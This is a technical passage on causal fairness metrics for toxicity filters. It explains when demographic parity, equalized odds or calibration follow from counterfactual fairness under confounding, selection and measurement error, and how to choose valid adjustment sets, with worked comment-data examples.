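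The causal direction between text and label is not always clear. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, calls the distinction between causal and anti-causal tasks "somewhat vexed" because many tasks fit either framing. Jin and colleagues class the sentiment of reviews as anti-causal, while *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) treats the direction in sentiment analysis as something to discover. In a fairness test, the direction depends on which label was recorded. If the labels are annotators' verdicts, the task is causal because the text causes the label, even if the platform ultimately cares about intent.

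The causal direction also matters outside fairness. Jin and colleagues argue that extra unlabelled text should help a classifier when the label causes the text (the anti-causal direction) but not when the text causes the label. The results of more than 100 published studies were consistent with this.

### Three parts of a comment

The paths are easier to follow with a letter for each of the three parts of a text that Veitch and colleagues distinguish:

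- U is the part that A does not affect (an unrelated obscenity).
- N is the part with no causal link to Y (a group's plain name).
- B is the part tied to both (a slur for one group).

The causal-direction graph has the arrows A → N, A → B, B → Y and U → Y. The anti-causal graph reverses the two arrows into Y, to Y → B and Y → U. In either graph, a confounder or selection may also link A and Y without passing through the text.

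The filter takes all three parts as input, but a counterfactually fair filter can depend only on U, because N and B might have been different if A had been. Veitch and colleagues define U so that this holds exactly. Any independence between U and A therefore also holds between a fair filter's output and A. If U is independent of A, every counterfactually fair filter satisfies demographic parity. If U is independent of A among comments with the same label, every such filter satisfies equalized odds.

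### Tracing the paths

Theorem 3.2 of Veitch and colleagues covers three cases. For a counterfactually fair filter:

1. In the anti-causal graph, f(X) ⊥ A | Y, which is equalized odds.
2. In the causal graph, if A and Y may be confounded but no selection acts on them, f(X) ⊥ A, which is demographic parity.
3. In the causal graph, if selection may act on A and Y but they are not confounded, and their association is purely spurious, f(X) ⊥ A | Y, which is equalized odds again.

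An association between the group A and the label Y is purely spurious if only confounding or selection links them, so that the group has no effect on the label through the text. We can derive each case by listing the paths between A and U.

The anti-causal graph has up to three:

- A → B ← Y → U
- A ← confounder → Y → U
- A → S ← Y → U

The first path is blocked because B is a collider. The second is open. The third is also open, because every comment in the dataset has S = 1, which holds the collider S fixed. All three paths run through Y, which is not a collider on any of them, so holding the label Y fixed blocks them all. Equalized odds is therefore valid whether the association comes from confounding, selection or both.

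For the causal graph with confounding, suppose the label is a moderator's decision. A politics forum has stricter moderators than a sport forum, and more of its comments mention the group. The paths are:

- A ← forum → Y ← U
- A → B → Y ← U

In this graph, the label Y is a collider on both paths, so they are blocked unless the analyst conditions on Y. Demographic parity doesn't condition on Y, so it is valid. Equalized odds compares comments with the same label, which opens both paths, so a perfectly fair filter can fail it. The association doesn't have to be purely spurious in this case, because the path through B is also blocked.

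*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves a similar result for Berkeley's graduate admissions records, that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity when there is no confounding. But demographic parity in this example is also prone to Simpson's paradox, in which a group has the lower admission rate overall but the higher rate within departments.

Selection on group and label adds this path to the causal graph:

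- A → S ← Y ← U

The path is open because the dataset holds S fixed, so U and A are associated among the collected comments and demographic parity fails even for a fair filter. Y is a non-collider on this path, so holding it fixed blocks the path. Equalized odds is then valid, but only if Y is not a collider on some other path, which is why Case 3 rules out confounding and the path through B.

None of the three cases applies in the causal direction when a dataset has both confounding and selection, as many do. Selecting on the label Y conditions on an effect of Y, which partly opens the path through the forum, and conditioning on Y itself opens it fully. Comparing error rates within each forum solves the problem in this example, because conditioning on the forum blocks one path and conditioning on Y blocks the other.

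The theorem also assumes that A and U have no common cause. Veitch and colleagues call this their main limitation, and it is a serious one for toxicity. When annotators see only the text, a news story can affect the label only by changing what people write. In the earlier bombing example, the path is mention ← story → harshness, and harshness is part of U. This path doesn't pass through the label, so a fair filter can fail both demographic parity and equalized odds. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* likewise shows that a fair predictor need not satisfy demographic parity if it uses variables that precede the protected attribute.

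Veitch and colleagues' confounded case fits labels that depend on something outside the text, such as the strictness of a forum's moderators. For labels from annotators who read comments out of context, the analyst usually has to hold the story or topic fixed. In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove more generally that a counterfactually fair prediction is independent of A given any valid adjustment set, and they recover the independences of Veitch and colleagues as special cases.

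### The 10,000 comments again

In the earlier example, 10% of comments were toxic whether or not they targeted a minority, but skewed data collection changed these rates to 40% and 18%. Suppose a filter ignores the target, catches 80% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 10% of non-toxic comments.

| | Target a minority | Other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Collected comments | 300 | 880 |
| Toxic comments flagged | 96 of 120 (80%) | 128 of 160 (80%) |
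| Non-toxic comments flagged | 18 of 180 (10%) | 72 of 720 (10%) |
| All comments flagged | 114 (38%) | 200 (23%) |
| Flags that are correct | 84% | 64% |
| Comments flagged in the full 10,000 | 17% | 17% |
| Flags that are correct in the full 10,000 | 47% | 47% |

The filter satisfies all three group metrics among the 10,000 comments that people wrote. In the collected dataset, it has a parity gap of 15 percentage points and a calibration gap of 20 points, both due entirely to the collector. It still satisfies equalized odds there, as case 3 predicts.

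Enforcing demographic parity would make this filter worse. Ignoring a random 40% of its flags on comments that target the minority would bring the flag rate in the dataset to 23% for both groups. The filter would then catch 48% of toxic comments that target the minority and 80% of other toxic comments.

Equalized odds remains valid because the collector's choices depend only on target and toxicity. Suppose instead that the collector searched for obscenities near the minority's name. In both groups, half of all toxic comments contain an obscenity. The filter catches 95% of those and 65% of the rest, so it still catches 80% overall. Because of the search, 90 of the 120 collected toxic comments that target the minority contain an obscenity, compared with 80 of the other 160. The filter now catches 87.5% of toxic comments in the first group and 80% in the second, although it treats both groups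 alike. The open path is target → S ← obscenity, which doesn't run through the label. For datasets built by keyword search, equalized odds is therefore much less secure than case 3 suggests.

### Measurement error and two kinds of selection

Anthis and Veitch extend the analysis to calibration and to incorrect labels. They describe three contexts and say that in each one, a filter is counterfactually fair if and only if it meets one particular metric. Their examples are about crime, medicine and lending, but each context has a counterpart in comment data.

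| Context | Path | Example with comments | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | A → Y ← actual toxicity ← U | Annotators overlook abuse of a minority | Demographic parity |
| Selection on label | A → S ← Y ← U | Readers report toxic comments more readily if they target a minority | Equalized odds |
| Selection on predictors | A → S ← U → Y | A collector searches for obscenities near a group's name | Calibration |

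Under measurement error, the recorded label is a collider between the group and actual toxicity. If annotators miss half of the 200 toxic comments that target the minority in the full, unselected set of 10,000 comments, the filter from the table still flags 17% of each group. But 80 of the toxic comments that it correctly flags are now labeled "non-toxic", so its false positive rate appears to be 14% for comments that target the minority and 10% for the rest. An analyst who relied on equalized odds would wrongly blame the filter for over-flagging because of the annotators' mistakes. This is plausible in practice, given the earlier evidence that annotators with more racist beliefs rate anti-Black language as toxic less often.

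Selection on the label is case 3 of the 2021 theorem. The keyword search selects on predictors, and the path between the group A and the label Y runs through U. Once U is known, A carries no further information about Y. Calibration is the natural candidate because it compares groups at the same prediction, but it works only if the prediction retains the information U carries about Y.

All three contexts rest on the assumption that nothing else in the graph causes A. This is reasonable when A is the author's group, but often wrong when A is the group a comment mentions, because the article under discussion helps determine which group that is. Analysts who draw different graphs for the same comments can also reach different conclusions about the same filter. In *Implementing Causal Perception*, Álvarez (2026) explains that this applies to fairness criteria in general, including counterfactual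 fairness, because each person evaluates them under an assumed causal model.

Anthis and Veitch tested the correspondence on Adult, a dataset of US census records used to predict whether a person has a high income. They assigned a simulated protected attribute at random to half the people. To make it affect the inputs, they set race to "Other" with 80% probability in one group. They introduced each bias in turn and trained a predictor that averages over both values of the attribute. This predictor is counterfactually fair by construction if the association is purely spurious. The table shows the size of its gaps between groups in percentage points.

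| Bias introduced | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | under 0.1 | 9.1 | 81.6 |
| Selection on label | 13.2 | 0.2 | 22.3 |
| Selection on predictors | 14.3 | 7.9 | 0.4 |

In each row, the gap is close to zero only for the metric that the theory predicts. With the wrong metric, a fair predictor would have looked unfair by 8 to 82 percentage points.

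Fairness also reduced accuracy less than it first appeared to. Under measurement error, the fair predictor scored 77.0% on the biased data, compared with 82.8% for a predictor that used the attribute freely. On unbiased data, the fair predictor was more accurate, at 82.0% compared with 80.3%. This gain was about one point under selection on the label and zero under selection on predictors.

Anthis and Veitch built the data to fit the graph, so these experiments confirm that the derivation works when the graph is right. The experiments test only one direction of the "if and only if". They show that a fair predictor met the metric, but they don't test whether predictors that met the metric were fair.

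### A filter that never flags anything

The "if and only if" between counterfactual fairness and calibration fails for a filter that never flags anything. Suppose a keyword search has produced a dataset in which 40% of comments about one group and 18% of comments about another are toxic. The filter is counterfactually fair, since its output would be the same whatever the group, and it also satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds. But it is not calibrated, because it gives every comment the same prediction while the two groups have different shares of toxic comments.

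Anthis and Veitch exclude this case by assuming faithfulness, which here means that the only independences among A, Y and the part of the text the filter uses are those the graph implies. A constant output violates this assumption because it is independent of toxicity even though the graph connects the two. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* notes that a predictor based on a coin flip is also counterfactually fair. Such a predictor would fail calibration for the same reason.

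A useful filter can fail calibration in the same way. Suppose readers find 40% of rude comments and 80% of vile comments toxic, whichever group the comments are about, and a filter flags both kinds. The search returns 50 rude and 150 vile comments about one group, and 150 rude and 50 vile comments about the other. Flags are then correct 70% of the time for the first group and 50% for the second. Neither the filter's flags nor the readers' judgments depend on the group, but calibration fails because a single flag covers two kinds of comment that the groups have in different proportions.

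Anthis and Veitch's proof has a gap because it replaces "comments with the same U" with "comments with the same prediction", which is valid only if the prediction keeps all the information in U about the label. A filter that gave 40% for rude comments and 80% for vile ones would meet this condition. For keyword-built data, an analyst should therefore test the filter's score for calibration, rather than its yes-or-no decisions. Even a fair score can fail this test if it is too coarse to keep that information.

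Fawkes and Evans show that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a counterfactually fair predictor can use only variables that A doesn't affect. If A affects all of them, only constant predictors are counterfactually fair. In a test by author, dialect may shape most of the wording of a comment, which leaves very little in U for a fair filter to use. It may then be impossible for any filter that does its job to be strictly counterfactually fair to authors.

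### When the target is part of the offence

Case 3, which covers the selected data most relevant here, requires the association to be purely spurious. That assumption is plausible for some senses of the identity attribute and doubtful for others.

It is reasonable to say that naming a group should not make a comment toxic in a test by mention, but in a test by target, attacking a minority may be part of what makes the comment toxic. Many definitions of hate speech cover only attacks on protected groups, so "I can't stand these people" may count as hate speech when it refers to immigrants but not when it refers to dentists. Readers who apply such a definition create the path target → B → label, so the group causes the label.

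In a small example, each target group has 1,000 comments, made up of 100 harsh attacks, 100 mild jabs and 800 neutral remarks. Readers call the harsh attacks toxic whoever the target is, but they call the mild jabs toxic only if the target is a minority. A filter that reacts only to harshness flags the 100 harsh attacks in each group.

| | Target a minority | Other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments written | 200 | 100 |
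| Toxic comments that the filter catches | 50% | 100% |
| All comments flagged | 10% | 10% |
| Comments flagged after skewed collection | 30% | 18% |

This filter is counterfactually fair with respect to the target but has an equalized-odds gap of 50 points. The gap arises because comments about the minority are labeled toxic at a lower level of harshness, so the toxic ones are milder on average and a filter based on harshness misses a larger share of them. Demographic parity still holds among all comments written, as stated in case 2. The last row applies the earlier collector's rates of 60%, 20% and 10%, and in the selected data the filter fails both demographic parity and equalized odds.

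The example also shows that the formal definition is too weak. Veitch and colleagues call an association purely spurious if Y ⊥ X | U, A, meaning that the rest of the text adds no information about the label once U and the group are known. The example satisfies this condition because harshness and target together determine the label, yet the target affects the label. Case 3 needs the stronger condition that no path runs from A through the text to Y. Anthis and Veitch state the requirement more clearly, saying that intervening on A must not affect Y and intervening on Y must not affect A.

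If the target of a comment is part of what makes it offensive, counterfactual fairness is the wrong goal for a test that compares targets. The harshness filter treats every target alike but fails to remove half the toxic comments about the minority. Its equalized-odds gap reflects a real failure to protect people, but is not evidence that the filter reacts to the group. Veitch and colleagues accept that a fair predictor discards B even where B would be informative in every setting, and they leave the analyst to judge which associations are spurious.

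Eisenstein argues that nobody can tell from data alone which correlations between words and labels are spurious. In his toy example, reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, so the word "pizza" predicts a positive review just as "delicious" does. An analyst has to know the language and the task to see that the first correlation would vanish among different reviewers and the second would not. For toxicity, the analyst has to know the annotators' instructions. If these define toxicity by rudeness, it is defensible to assume that the target does not affect the label. If they mention protected groups, the analyst should assume that it does.

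In tests by author, the author's group affects whether a comment is really toxic, because whether a reclaimed slur is hostile depends on who writes it. Annotators who see only the text cannot know who wrote it, so the recorded label will miss much of this effect. The association between group and label in the dataset may then look more spurious than it is.

### What happened when researchers enforced the metrics

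Veitch and colleagues tested their theory in 2021 on the small language model BERT. During training, they added a penalty that grew with the difference between the model's scores for two groups. One version compared all texts, which pushes the model towards demographic parity, and the other compared texts with the same label, which pushes it towards equalized odds.

The first experiment used Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, with star ratings as the label. This data is anti-causal because reviewers write the text to explain the rating. Veitch and colleagues attached one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the", and selected reviews so that the suffix was associated with the rating. They then swapped the suffixes and counted how often the predicted label changed. With the equalized-odds penalty, which matches the graph, 1.4% of predictions changed, compared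 with 2.8% in the best result with the parity penalty.

The second experiment swapped positive adjectives in the reviews' own wording for negative ones. In the causal task, the model predicted whether readers had found a review helpful, and the parity penalty made it less sensitive to the swaps. In the anti-causal task, the model predicted whether the product had a "Clothing" tag. The equalized-odds penalty reduced this sensitivity, but the mismatched parity penalty made the model more sensitive than it was without any penalty.

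So choosing the wrong metric can do harm as well as waste effort, at least for this model and these reviews. None of the data concerned toxicity, and the experiments covered only the first two cases of the theorem. The association in the causal task came from setting different helpful-vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews, which imitates confounding. Veitch and colleagues did not test the causal direction with selection, which is the case that would apply to a skewed collection of annotated comments. The closest evidence for that case is the Adult experiment, which uses tabular data.

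### Why the best predictor may fail where a fair one passes

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, seem to contradict case 3. A supplementary table lists which properties a model is certain to have under each graph and selection rule. When selection depends on both group and label, none of the graphs guarantees equalized odds or calibration across groups. (They apply both metrics to scores instead of yes-or-no decisions.)

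The results are compatible because they concern different filters, judged on different comments.

| | Veitch and colleagues; Anthis and Veitch | Pfohl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Type of filter | Uses only the part of the text that the group doesn't affect | Best possible predictor of the label from its inputs |
| Comments used to judge it | The selected dataset | The full population |
| Selection on group and label | Equalized odds holds if the association is purely spurious | Neither equalized odds nor calibration is guaranteed |

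The best possible predictor, which Pfohl and colleagues call Bayes-optimal, outputs the exact probability of the label in its training data, so it uses the group whenever the group helps predict the label. In the 10,000-comment example, selection multiplied the odds of toxicity by 6 for comments that target the minority and by 2 for the others. A model trained on the collected comments, with the target as an input, will learn these inflated odds. If two comments differ only in their target and the filter in the earlier table would flag both, the model gives the one about the minority an 84% chance of being toxic and the other a 64% chance. In the full population, both have a 47% chance. A platform that hid everything above 70% would hide only the comment about the minority.

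The model's scores are correct in the dataset, but in the population they are wrong by different amounts for each group. In the population, a comment scored at 64% has a 23% chance of being toxic if it targets the minority and a 47% chance if it doesn't. This is why the table doesn't list calibration as guaranteed. But the filter that ignores the target catches 80% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 10% of the others in both groups, and these rates are the same in the dataset and the population.

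Other selection rules distort the best predictor less. If selection depends only on the label, it multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor in every group. A model that takes the group as an input then gives wrong scores, but a given score corresponds to the same true probability in every group. If selection depends only on the text and the group, as with a keyword search, a model that uses both stays correct in the full population in theory, but in practice it can't learn the right probabilities for kinds of comment that the search never returned.

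Pfohl and colleagues checked part of this by simulation. They trained models on 50,000 selected examples and tested them on 20,000 from the full population, with selection that depended on the inputs, on the label, or on both label and group. In the last setting, they kept 50% of the positive examples in one group and 25% in the other, and 80% of the negative examples in both. The calibration curves came out as they had predicted. The simulated data had a single numerical input, and under selection they checked calibration but not equalized odds.

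A toxicity filter receives only text, but comments usually name the group they attack, so the filter can usually infer the group. Pfohl and colleagues show that a model that can infer the group almost perfectly from its inputs behaves much as if it had been given the group directly. A filter trained on skewed comments is therefore likely to learn the collector's preferences unless its developers take steps to counter this. The risk is smaller when the group is the author's, because dialect reveals it less reliably.

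A particular filter may still have a fairness property where the table lists no guarantee. A few of these entries also look too strict. In one graph, groups differ in how many of their comments are toxic, but toxic comments have the same distribution of text in every group, and so do harmless ones. Any filter that uses only the text then satisfies equalized odds in the full population, however its training data were selected. Pfohl and colleagues state this for data without selection, but their table lists no guarantee whenever selection depends on the group.

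## Which variables may enter an adjustment set

Demographic parity compares groups without adjusting for any variable, and equalized odds adjusts only for the label. Neither is enough when a news story confounds the comparison or when a collector finds texts by searching for obscenities near a group's name. The analyst then has to adjust for something else, and a bad choice of variable can hide a gap between groups or create one.

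### A valid set, by formula and by graph

An adjustment set Z is valid if it correctly answers a hypothetical question: what share of comments would the filter flag if every comment had identity attribute a? The formula is

P(f(X(a)) = 1) = Σ_z P(f(X) = 1 | A = a, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

The formula averages group a's flag rates across the values of Z, weighting each rate by that value's share of all comments. In the earlier example of the sport and politics forums, with the forum as Z, it gives the equally weighted rates of 13% for group R and 4.4% for group S. If the forum is the only common cause of mention and score, mentioning group R instead of group S raises the flag rate by 8.6 percentage points.

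Whether the formula is right depends on the graph. Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins (2012), in *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects*, give a test called the adjustment criterion. A causal path is one whose arrows all point from A towards f(X), and a descendant of a variable is anything that its arrows eventually lead to. Z is valid if it meets two conditions:

- Z blocks every non-causal path between A and f(X).
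- Z contains no variable on a causal path from A to f(X), and no descendant of such a variable.

Descendants matter because they carry information about their causes. If readers report comments that contain slurs, comparing only comments with the same number of reports partly holds the slurs fixed. The criterion is also complete, meaning that if an adjustment set fails it, the formula is wrong for at least one probability distribution that fits the graph, so the set can give the right answer only by chance.

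Pearl's older back-door criterion is stricter because it excludes every descendant of A. Shpitser and colleagues give the example of a drug whose users later take up heavy drinking, too late for the alcohol to affect the outcome. Adjusting for drinking is harmless there, although the back-door criterion forbids it. They also prove that removing all descendants of the treatment from a valid set leaves another valid set, so adjustment in a random sample never requires such variables.

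They also prove that if the recorded variables contain a valid set, the analyst can use all recorded ancestors of A and f(X) that are not on a causal path. In that case, an analyst who knows that site, date and thread all come before the comment can include all three without knowing how they affect one another. The result doesn't allow for selection.

### From adjustment sets to fairness metrics

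Lemma 4.2 of Fawkes and Evans is the result mentioned earlier that connects adjustment sets to fairness. For any counterfactually fair filter and any valid adjustment set Z,

f(X) ⊥ A | Z

The reasoning compares comments from groups a and a′ that have the same value of Z:

1. Comments from group a′ already read as they would with attribute a′, so their observed flag rate is the rate for f(X(a′)).
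2. A fair filter gives the same output to X(a′) and X(a), so this is also the rate for f(X(a)) in group a′.
3. Because Z is valid, f(X(a)) has the same rate in both groups.
4. In group a, the rate for f(X(a)) is the observed flag rate, so the two observed rates are equal.

The third step uses the independence f(X(a)) ⊥ A | Z, known as conditional ignorability. Shpitser and colleagues prove that the adjustment formula holds in every model with a given graph if and only if this independence also holds in every such model. The lemma needs slightly less than strict fairness. It is enough that changing A would leave the distribution of predictions the same among comments that match on some larger set of variables containing Z. The lemma's converse does not hold, so independence does not establish that a filter is fair.

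The familiar metrics are special cases, and other valid sets give metrics without standard names.

| Graph | Valid set | What a fair filter satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| Causal direction, forum affects A and the label | Empty | Demographic parity |
| Anti-causal direction | {Y} | Equalized odds |
| Causal direction, selection on A and Y, purely spurious | {Y} | Equalized odds |
| Story affects mention and harshness, no selection | {story} | Demographic parity within each story |
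| Forum affects A and Y, selection on A and Y, purely spurious | {forum, Y} | Equalized odds within each forum |

Calibration is missing because it is a condition on the label among comments with the same prediction, and the lemma does not yield that condition for any choice of Z.

The third and fifth rows depend on splitting the text into parts. If the whole comment were a single node X, the label would be a descendant of X, which lies on the path A → X → f(X), so the criterion would rule out the label. After the split, the label descends only from U, the part of the text that A doesn't affect. If readers also judge a comment by a slur specific to one group, the label descends from that slur too, so holding the label fixed is no longer valid.

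### A false gap that severity explains

These two rows also depend on a version of the lemma for selected data, in which the third step has to hold among comments with S = 1. Z must therefore block every non-causal path, including those that selection opens. Rohde and Hazlett (2023), in *Revisiting sample selection as a threat to internal validity*, show these paths by drawing a dashed line, or "bridge", between any two variables that become associated because the data include only selected cases.

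In the 10,000-comment example, 200 toxic comments target a minority and 800 target others. Suppose half of each group is explicit and half is veiled, meaning hostile but politely worded. The filter catches 95% of explicit comments and 65% of veiled ones, whoever the target is. Volunteers watch for abuse of the minority and report 60% of it, whether explicit or veiled. Nobody watches as closely for abuse of others, so readers report 30% of the explicit comments and only 10% of the veiled ones. The dataset contains the reported comments.

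| Toxic comments | Target a minority | Other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit, written | 100 | 400 |
| Veiled, written | 100 | 400 |
| Explicit, in the dataset | 60 | 120 |
| Veiled, in the dataset | 60 | 40 |
| Explicit, caught | 57 of 60 (95%) | 114 of 120 (95%) |
| Veiled, caught | 39 of 60 (65%) | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| All caught in the dataset | 96 of 120 (80%) | 140 of 160 (87.5%) |

The filter appears to protect the minority 7.5 points less well, but the gap disappears among comments of the same severity. It arises because half the collected abuse of the minority is veiled, compared with a quarter of the other collected abuse. The open path is target → S ← severity → f(X). Holding severity fixed blocks this path, but equalized odds can't, because all these comments already have the same label.

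In this example, severity doesn't depend on the target, so the adjustment removes only the false gap. The volunteers' diligence makes the filter look worse for the group they are protecting. In the earlier example of a search for obscenities near the minority's name, the same filter looked better for the minority, at 87.5% compared with 80%.

### When adjustment repairs selection and when it needs outside data

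Holding severity fixed shows that the filter treats the groups alike, but not how many comments it would flag across the whole site. In *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) work out when such quantities can be recovered from selected data. Their first theorem implies that, without further assumptions, we can recover a group's flag rate in the population from the dataset alone only if f(X) ⊥ S | A, meaning that selection is independent of the prediction within each group.

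Selection in the severity example depends on toxicity and severity, so the dataset fails this test. Outside data can help. Suppose C is a set of variables that makes the prediction independent of selection within each group. The population rate is then

P(f(X) = 1 | A = a) = Σ_c P(f(X) = 1 | A = a, C = c, S = 1) × P(C = c | A = a)

The first factor comes from the dataset and the second from outside it. Here C is the type of comment. A random sample of the site would show that 5% of comments about each group are explicit and toxic, 5% are veiled and toxic, and 90% are harmless. The filter flags 95%, 65% and 10% of these, respectively, so the true flag rate for both groups is 4.75 + 3.25 + 9 = 17%.

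A filter will score any text, so an analyst with a random sample could also measure the overall flag rate directly. The formula is more useful for rare kinds of comment. A random sample of 1,000 comments would contain about ten veiled attacks on the minority, too few to measure a catch rate but enough to estimate roughly how common they are. The catch rate comes from the dataset, which has 60.

Correa, Tian and Bareinboim (2018), in *Generalized Adjustment Under Confounding and Selection Biases*, cover confounding and selection together. They distinguish three cases by how much outside data an analyst has:

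| Outside data | Weights in the adjustment formula |
|---|---|
| None | P(z \| S = 1) |
| On every variable in Z | P(z) |
| On part of Z, called T | P(rest of Z \| T, S = 1) × P(T) |

In every case, Z and S together must block the non-causal paths, and Z must contain no variable on a causal path and no descendant of such a variable. Correa and colleagues also require that T separate the outcome from S in the graph with the first arrow of each causal path from A removed. With no outside data, T is empty, so the outcome and S must already be separate in that graph.

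Needing only partial data can save a lot of work. Suppose a story affects whom people mention, how harsh they are and how long the thread grows, and an archive keeps long threads more often than short ones. The analyst has to adjust for the story, but identifying the story behind every comment on the site would be laborious. Thread lengths for the whole site are enough, because selection depends on the story only through length. The archived comments show how common each story is at each length, and the site's own records show how common each length is. In Correa and colleagues' medical example, headaches take the place of thread length and a genetic condition takes the place of the story.

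Adjustment sets that remove confounding equally well in the population may not all work in selected data. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) describes a graph with three such sets, only one of which is usable with selected data alone. The other two are not, because the adjustment formula also needs the distribution of the set's variables, which selection distorts.

Correa and colleagues' conditions are complete for adjustment, but other methods can sometimes recover an effect when adjustment can't. In the thesis *Data Quality in Causal Machine Learning with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), Fawkes writes that complete conditions are still unknown for recovering effects when any method and outside data are allowed. Fawkes also argues that selection bias is almost always present in applications of fair machine learning and makes most causal effects impossible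 to identify from observational data alone. This problem is somewhat easier to address in toxicity tests, since many platforms could draw a random sample of their own comments.

### No effect, or how large an effect

An analyst who only wants to know whether the identity attribute has any effect can compare the groups at each value of Z and skip the population weights. In the severity example, the gap is zero for both explicit and veiled comments, so any weighted average of the two gaps is also zero. The catch rate itself does depend on the weights, and for both groups it is 84% with the dataset's mix of severity and 80% with the population's.

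When a filter does treat the groups differently, the size of the overall effect also depends on the weights given to explicit and veiled comments. Suppose another filter catches 95% of explicit comments in both groups, but only 45% of veiled attacks on the minority, compared with 65% of other veiled attacks. The gap is zero for explicit comments and 20 points for veiled ones.

| Mix of severity used as weights | Explicit | Veiled | Average gap |
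|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 50% | 50% | 10 points |
| All toxic comments in the dataset | 64% | 36% | 7 points |
| Other groups' toxic comments in the dataset | 75% | 25% | 5 points |

All three averages show that the filter is worse for the minority, but only the first measures how large the problem is on the site. If the gaps at different severities had opposite signs, an average could be zero, so the separate comparisons are worth reporting.

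Rohde and Hazlett make a similar distinction between the effect among selected cases and the effect in the population. Estimating the effect among selected cases requires fewer assumptions and no outside data. A platform that plans to use a filter only on reported comments may need only that estimate.

The odds ratio, one group's odds of an outcome divided by the other's, can sometimes be recovered from selected data without weights. *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2012) gives a condition for this. The two-page version from 2011 includes the simplest case, where selection depends on only the group or only the outcome.

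Suppose a filter flags 200 of a site's 1,000 comments that mention one group and 100 of the 1,000 that mention another, and a moderation queue holds every flagged comment plus a random tenth of the rest. The flag rates in the queue are 71% (200 of 280) and 53% (100 of 190), so the gap is 19 points, compared with 10 on the site. But the odds ratio is 2.25 in both places, and an analyst who knows that equal numbers of comments mention each group can recover the original rates of 20% and 10%. Neither result holds if moderators also add comments about one group more readily, because selection then depends on both the group and the flag.

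### Topic, slurs and other candidates

Most variables in comment data can have more than one role. The table shows arrows that would put each variable in each role. The second column includes variables that lie on a confounding path but are not the common cause.

| Variable | Confounder: hold fixed | Mediator: leave free | Collider: leave free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | mention ← topic → harshness | author's group → topic → score | mention → topic tag ← harshness |
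| Thread | mention ← thread → tone | author's group → choice of thread → tone | target → thread locked ← harshness |
| Severity | target ← hostility → severity → score | target → severity → score | target → severity ← mood → sarcasm → score |
| Slurs | mention ← quarrel → general insults → score | target → slur for that group → score | target → slur ← hostility → threats → score |
| Dialect | mention ← author's dialect → wording | author's group → dialect → score | author's group → dialect ← region → topic → score |
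| Author history | target ← past hostility → tone | author's group → past removals → guarded tone | author's group → past removals ← hostility → tone |
| Label | target ← dispute → intent → wording | target → intent → wording | target → label ← harshness |

**Topic and thread** are usually the safest choices in a test by mention, because the article and its thread exist before the comment does. They are riskier in a test by author, because a person's group may influence which articles they read. Topic is also riskier when software infers it from the comment. The software might label an angry remark about a mosque "terrorism" and a calm one "planning". The inferred topic then depends on both the group and the harshness, which makes it a collider.

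Slurs against a group appear in a comment because it targets that group, while general insults may come from a heated thread. A count of all offensive words combines the two, so adjusting for it removes some of the confounding and some of the effect.

**Dialect** is usually a mediator in a test by author, so matching comments on it hides unfairness. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Classifier Fairness with Collider Bias*, give a similar example with salaries. A classifier predicts high pay for everyone in suburb A and low pay for everyone in suburb B. Among six equally educated people, two of the three white people live in A, compared with one of the three Black people. Comparing people within the same suburb finds no discrimination, but comparing all six shows that the classifier predicts high pay for twice as many white people as Black people. Xu and colleagues attribute the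 failure to detect this to collider bias. For the classifier's own output, suburb is better described as a mediator, because it is an input that depends on race. Holding suburb fixed hides the disparity whether it is treated as a collider or a mediator.

**Author history** can serve as a proxy for hostility, which nobody records directly. People who have posted abuse before may both choose minorities as targets and write more harshly about anyone. Past posts measure hostility better than past removals do, because moderators may have removed comments by some groups too readily. In a test that compares groups of authors, past removals would then be partly an effect of the author's group. Civil Comments has no user IDs, so an analyst can't get either measure from it.

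**Annotators** don't appear in the table because the filter's input doesn't include who labelled a comment. They matter when the analyst compares comments with the same label. Suppose a platform sends comments that target a minority to annotators from that minority, and these annotators are stricter. The comparison then opens the path target → annotator → label ← harshness → score. Holding the annotator fixed as well closes it.

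In this example, the annotator is a descendant of the target but isn't on a causal path to the score, so the adjustment criterion allows it and the back-door criterion doesn't. In a random sample, the analyst could avoid this conflict by adjusting for neither the label nor the annotator. But if selection depends on the target and the label, the valid adjustment set is {label, annotator}.

Equalized odds always holds **the label** fixed, but adjusting for the label needs the same justification as adjusting for any other variable. If hate speech is defined as covering only attacks on protected groups, the label is a collider between target and harshness. A label that records the author's intent can be a confounder when a dispute prompts both the hostility and the choice of target, or a mediator when the target itself provokes the hostility.

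### When attackers are cruder towards minorities

Severity is the hardest variable to decide on because it can be both a mediator and a source of selection bias in the same dataset. So far, half the toxic comments in each group were explicit. Suppose instead that people are cruder when they attack the minority, so that 80% of those comments are explicit, compared with 50% of other toxic comments. The number of toxic comments, the filter and the reporting rates stay the same.

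| Catch rate for toxic comments | Target a minority | Other comments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comments written | 89% | 80% | 9 points |
| Comments in the dataset | 89% | 87.5% | 1.5 points |
| Explicit comments in the dataset | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Veiled comments in the dataset | 65% | 65% | 0 |

The target of a toxic comment changes how often the filter catches it by 9 points, because the target affects the comment's severity, meaning how crude it is. In the dataset, the gap is 1.5 points without adjusting for severity and zero after adjusting. No adjustment set recovers the 9-point effect from this dataset alone, because adjusting for severity removes the effect along the path target → severity → score, and not adjusting leaves the selection bias in place.

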